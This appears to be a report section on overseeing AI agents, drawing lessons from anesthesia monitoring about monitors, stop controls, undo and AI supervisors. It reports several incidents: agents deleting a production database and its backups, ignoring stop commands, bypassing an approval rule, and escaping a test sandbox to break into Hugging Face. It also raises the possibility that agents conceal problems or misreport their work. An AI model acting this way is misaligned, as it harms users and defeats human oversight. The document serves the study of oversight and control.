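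The larger problem is that the figures don't measure how well people supervise, because nobody counted the errors that users failed to interrupt. A 9% interruption rate could be excellent if something goes wrong in 10% of turns, but poor if something goes wrong in 30%. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, and may set the agent harder tasks.

Surveys have found similar results. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%). Only 34% listed a risky or destructive command as a reason. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 69% sometimes interrupted or redirected an agent as it worked, but 40% sometimes let it run with little monitoring.

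Watching an agent continuously is easy when the work is short, and the median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, which is long enough for accuracy to decline in Mackworth's clock test. People who run agents for that long often do something else in the meantime. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study spotted a wrong assumption only because they happened to be watching at the right time.

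An agent that stops to ask a question can bring such a person's attention back to the task. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't protect against a silent failure, in which the agent carries on as though nothing were wrong.

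### When the damage is already done

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to files. The reports included confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Some agents had erased whole drives, overwritten source code or leaked passwords.

In 83% of the damage and attack reports that showed whether the user was aware of the harm, the user noticed it immediately. But of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved harm that nobody could fully undo. A command can delete a folder in less than a second, so even a user who notices at once is too late. In operating-room terms, the rescue window is shorter than T(notice).

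These percentages don't apply to agents in general, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed and are more likely to complain publicly about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute. The reports do show that live watching is the wrong safeguard for some failures, no matter how attentive the watcher is.

Requiring users to approve actions in advance could have stopped some of this damage, but it has weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action (a few reports had both problems). For instance, a prompt to run a setup script may show the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files, so reading the prompt more carefully would not help much.

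Another approach is to give the supervisor more time to step in, much as extra oxygen gives an anesthesiologist more time to place a breathing tube. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It also lets the agent inspect the effects of each command and undo them. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents corrected the damage themselves in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

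This protection doesn't cover every harm. Nobody can undo a password leak, so the system has to ask before an agent reads sensitive files. Someone also still has to review the accumulated changes at the end, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent failures in that kind of review.

### Disagreement about when to step in

Even an attentive supervisor needs to know when to interrupt. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three trained people the same written instructions and a record of an agent fixing an error in astronomy software. They marked which of the agent's 56 actions called for someone to stop it, make it reconsider or ask it to explain what was unclear.

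The three people marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. Six actions were marked by two people, and none by all three. If each person had chosen actions at random, we would expect between four and five matches between two people. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.047, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. One person at first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again after a clearer briefing. The evidence also comes from a single record, in which the agent eventually fixed the error without help, so there may have been no point at which someone needed to step in. People would probably agree more about an agent that was about to delete a customer database.

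Anesthesiologists disagree about timing too. In Matern and colleagues' simulation, the earliest and latest recognition of the same crisis were seven minutes apart. But anesthesiologists share some reference points, such as a blood pressure below which organs may be damaged. Someone supervising an agent that has failed at three repairs has no equivalent threshold for deciding when to step in.

This makes live supervisors hard to train or evaluate. If experts can't agree on the right moment to step in, a researcher can't tell who stepped in late. One solution is to base the decision on what an action could damage instead of how well the work seems to be going. Wu and colleagues found some support for this among developers, 65% of whom wanted agents to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. An organization can write such a rule and test whether people follow it.

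## What carries over to the scalable oversight of AI agents

An anesthesia professional looks after one patient at a time, but a developer may start dozens of agents, which together take more actions in an hour than anyone could read. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work is too fast, large or difficult to check directly. Much of the research is about how a weaker overseer, such as a person or a small AI model, can supervise a stronger system.

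Live monitoring by a person is only one part of overseeing AI agents. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which mostly finds and corrects them afterward or sets policy. By this definition, limiting an agent's access to files is control, and auditing its logs is oversight. Software that flags unusual behavior and alerts a person also counts as oversight, but it can prevent harm only if that person has a working way to stop the agent.

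### How the two jobs compare

| | Anesthesia | Supervising AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Usually minutes | Seconds to weeks |
| Systems per person | One patient | Often several agents, sometimes thousands |
| Signs of trouble | A few measurements with known normal ranges | Long records of actions, with few agreed thresholds |
| Types of failure | Mostly known, many with a standard treatment | Broad types known, few standard responses |
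| Practice | Mannequins that imitate a patient | Exact replays of real failures |
| Concealment | The patient's body doesn't try to hide a problem | An agent might |

The number of agents one person supervises matters because emergencies can coincide. Suppose each agent needs its supervisor's attention 5% of the time (an invented figure). While a person supervising ten agents is dealing with one, there is a 37% chance at any moment that at least one of the other nine needs attention too.

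Agent failures fall into recognizable types. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 of them. They found 23 more incidents in a sample of reports that their search had passed over, and all 23 fit the same types. But the types are broad. The most common, "boundary violation," means the agent did more than the user asked. It covers an agent that bought a dozen eggs when a journalist asked it only to find cheap ones, and another that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. An anesthesia professional who diagnoses malignant hyperthermia knows which drug to give, but a supervisor can't tell what to do next just from knowing that a failure is a boundary violation.

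Practice should be easier to arrange with agents than with patients, because software can restore the exact situation before an error. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used such replays to test AI supervisors. Its results suggest that good practice cases become scarce as agents improve. When Canale and Soulis ran a stronger agent 210 times to collect new failures, they found only three that it made consistently, and it usually succeeded when they replayed those. Bainbridge's point that the most successful automation may need the most operator training also applies here.

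Anesthesia provides little evidence about concealment. A monitor can be wrong, but the patient's body doesn't manipulate it to hide a problem. An agent could misreport its work, for instance because its training rewarded it for appearing successful. A supervisor therefore needs some signals that the agent can't alter, such as a log that a separate system keeps.

### Pausing and undoing

Some differences make AI agents easier to oversee than anesthesia. An anesthesia professional can't pause the patient or try the operation on a copy, but many agents can wait an hour with almost no harm, so a supervisor can stop one first and diagnose the problem later. A developer can also let an agent work on a copy of a database, or keep a record of its changes and reverse them.

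The 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected are a useful test of how far these advantages hold in practice. In 242 of them, the agent had high autonomy, meaning that it led the work while the person only delegated, approved or observed.

| What went wrong | All 695 incidents | 242 with high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The problem was visible, but nobody had time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
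| Nobody could effectively repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

These are counts of published reports, and one incident can appear in several rows, so they can't measure how often agents carry on after someone tries to stop them. Some of the failed attempts involved chatbots that continued an unwanted conversation, which is a different problem from an agent that keeps deleting files. Still, the 17 cases with high autonomy are enough to show that developers can't assume a stop command will work.

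In one of them, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent start deleting the emails in her inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. In another, a telecommunications company's agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

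One problem is that people often give limits and stop commands through the same channel as every other instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition isn't a firm barrier. Users who regained control usually did so from outside, through a second device or an administrator. A smart speaker in Germany that played loud music at 2 a.m. stopped only after police entered the apartment and unplugged it.

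A stop control for an agent should be as independent of the agent as the self-inflating bag is of the anesthesia machine beside it. For example, the control could end the agent's program or cancel its passwords without the agent's cooperation.

Undoing an action also takes preparation. A Google coding agent that was clearing one project's temporary files deleted a whole section of the user's drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent removed a stranger from a booking waitlist while testing what it could do, and could not restore that person's place. Wang and colleagues conclude that undo works only where designers have made sure that each action preserves whatever is needed to reverse it.

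### A deletion that takes nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a US company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had run into a login problem during a routine task, searched the company's files and found an access key. The company had created the key for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletion. The agent used it to delete the database with a single command to Railway, the cloud provider.

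*Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that PocketOS got its data back, but only after more than 30 hours of disruption. *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* (Computing) reports that the same command also deleted the backups. Backups are a poor fallback if the agent can delete them along with the original data.

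The table applies the time condition for rescue to this case. The first column uses the nine seconds as the rescue window, with the response times assumed earlier for a disconnected breathing circuit. The second assumes the provider holds every deletion for 24 hours and nobody looks at the alert until the next morning.

| | Immediate deletion, person watching | Deletion held for 24 hours, nobody watching |
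|---|---|---|
| T(notice) | 10 s | 12 h |
| T(diagnose) | 15 s | 30 min |
| T(act) | 10 s | 5 min |
| Total | 35 s | 12 h 35 min |
| Rescue window | 9 s | 24 h |
| Result | 26 s too late | 11 h 25 min to spare |

Someone who slept through the night still succeeds in the second column, but in the first, even an attentive person fails. Anesthetists reacted to a buzzer in one second, and a person who reacted that quickly here would have only eight seconds left to understand the problem and stop it. Stopping the agent might not have helped, because the command had already gone to another company's computers.

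The 24-hour figure is invented, but providers can build this kind of delay. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway has since added one. A key that couldn't delete anything would have been better, because no rescue would have been needed.

### AI supervisors as a new kind of alarm

An AI supervisor is a model that checks another agent's actions while that agent works. It can alert a person, like a hospital alarm that compares one reading with a limit, but it can consider an action in the context of the whole task. It can also block the action, much as Sedasys paused its own drug delivery, and so prevent harm that happens too quickly for a person to stop.

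Canale and Soulis tested five AI supervisors in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, canceled orders and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor received the record so far and either allowed the action or replaced it with another. The supervisor could intervene once per run and did not know whether the run would otherwise fail.

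To measure the effect of an intervention, the researchers restored the situation just before it. They let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own, then compared the success rates. The net gain below is this effect averaged over 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure, minus 5 percentage points for each interruption.

| Supervisor | Gain in success on the 62 failing runs | False alarms on the 25 good runs | Net gain over all 87 |
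|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 | 29.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

These are large gains. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, so checking every irreversible action may be affordable. The false alarms also did little damage, because the agent usually still completed the task.

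All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but none raised the success rate in those runs by even half. Intervening was much easier than choosing the right correction. Similarly, anesthesiologists in simulated crises often detected a problem long before they treated it adequately.

A supervisor's ability to explain a failure afterward was also a poor guide to whether it could prevent one. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it had the full record of a failed run and could choose where to intervene, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised live. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. Developers should therefore test a supervisor on live runs before relying on it.

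The experiment covers only one simulated workplace, and its agents were small models making honest mistakes. It can't show whether a supervisor would catch an agent that was trying to hide something.

### What rare failures mean for the person who gets the alerts

About 71% of the runs in the experiment were heading for failure, so nearly every alert was correct. Failures are much rarer in most real work. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a day, one of which is heading for failure, and the supervisors perform as they did in the experiment.

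| Supervisor | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 320 | 0.3% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash raised false alarms in 2 of 25 good runs (8%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. If the 8% is right and each alert takes five minutes to check, one person would spend nearly seven hours a day checking alerts to find a single failure.

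That person is more like a ward nurse than an anesthesia professional, because they have to leave other work, open an unfamiliar record and reconstruct what the agent was doing. Alarm fatigue is therefore a greater concern.

Requiring a second AI supervisor to agree would cut the false alerts from 80 to about six a day if the two made independent errors. But models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

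Whether a supervisor is worth running also depends on how bad an interruption is. The experiment's 5-point penalty makes each interruption one-twentieth as bad as a failed task. With that penalty, and if false alarms do no other harm, Gemini 3.8 Flash is worth running only when more than about 1% of tasks would otherwise fail, and GPT-6 Luna only when more than about 5% would. But an interruption is trivial compared with a deleted database, so it makes sense to tolerate many more false alarms before an action like that. For minor errors, the AI supervisor could correct the agent without alerting anyone.

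### When people noticed the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchange messages and reach the internet without permission |
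| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system, and took it offline |
| July 7 | The tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion and stop the tests |

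OpenAI's staff received the first security alert two weeks before the break-in. They noticed signs of trouble but did not recognize what the signs meant, which was a bigger problem than a lack of warning. The people who led the July 5 response did not know how important the agents' messages to one another were. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the tests restart, which is a little like treating low blood pressure without looking for the bleeding.

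The signs probably look clearer now than they did then, but OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

OpenAI's supervisors did not deliberately end the intrusion either. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research investigated it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They think an unexpected external process probably shut these agents down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests.

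According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security signals first flagged the attack. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a severe alert reaches a person within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had AI monitors that read its models' reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although an attack is easier to detect once the company has studied it. But an earlier alert would have achieved little if staff had again decided to let the test continue.

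Changing what happens after an alert may therefore matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity, even if they are unsure, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that develops over days, but far too slow to stop a nine-second deletion. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic for severe problems.

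Wijk and colleagues needed AI even to find out what had happened, because they had about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The other AI agents they used to analyze these records made errors that went unnoticed for some time by the investigators, who also couldn't rule out that the agents had misled them. An AI supervisor makes it possible to review this much material, but someone still has to check the supervisor's work.

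### What each view would have a developer do

Suppose a developer is about to give a coding agent access to a company's customer database.

Defenders of monitoring would assign a trained person to a small number of agents. They would decide in advance which signals that person must see, much as the Harvard standards did for anesthesia, and collect those signals from outside the agent. For example, the database itself could report how many records it holds and sound an alarm if the number falls sharply. The person would also have a stop control that works without the agent's cooperation. This is good advice for problems that develop over several minutes.

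Followers of Bainbridge would first identify the failures that happen too fast for anyone to stop. They would automatically block or delay the actions that could cause them. If neither were possible and the damage would be unacceptable, they would not connect the agent. The supervisor would also regularly do some of the work by hand and practice on replayed failures.

A long period without trouble would be a reason for more practice. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used the car's automated driving system for months before a fatal crash. On the final drive, the system was on for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

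Supporters of the team view would decide who can stop the agent, rehearse the response to an alert and make pausing the default when nobody is sure. They would plant errors to test both the human and the AI supervisors, require a second person to approve major changes, and make sure the agent can't get around this approval rule. An Amazon coding agent got around such a rule after it inherited an engineer's access rights, and its changes took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

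Which advice matters most depends largely on how fast the harm occurs. Bainbridge's automatic safeguards could have saved the PocketOS database, but a better-trained watcher or a larger team would not have. The July intrusion lasted for days and set off alerts beforehand, so a rehearsed response and a rule to pause when in doubt would probably have helped more.
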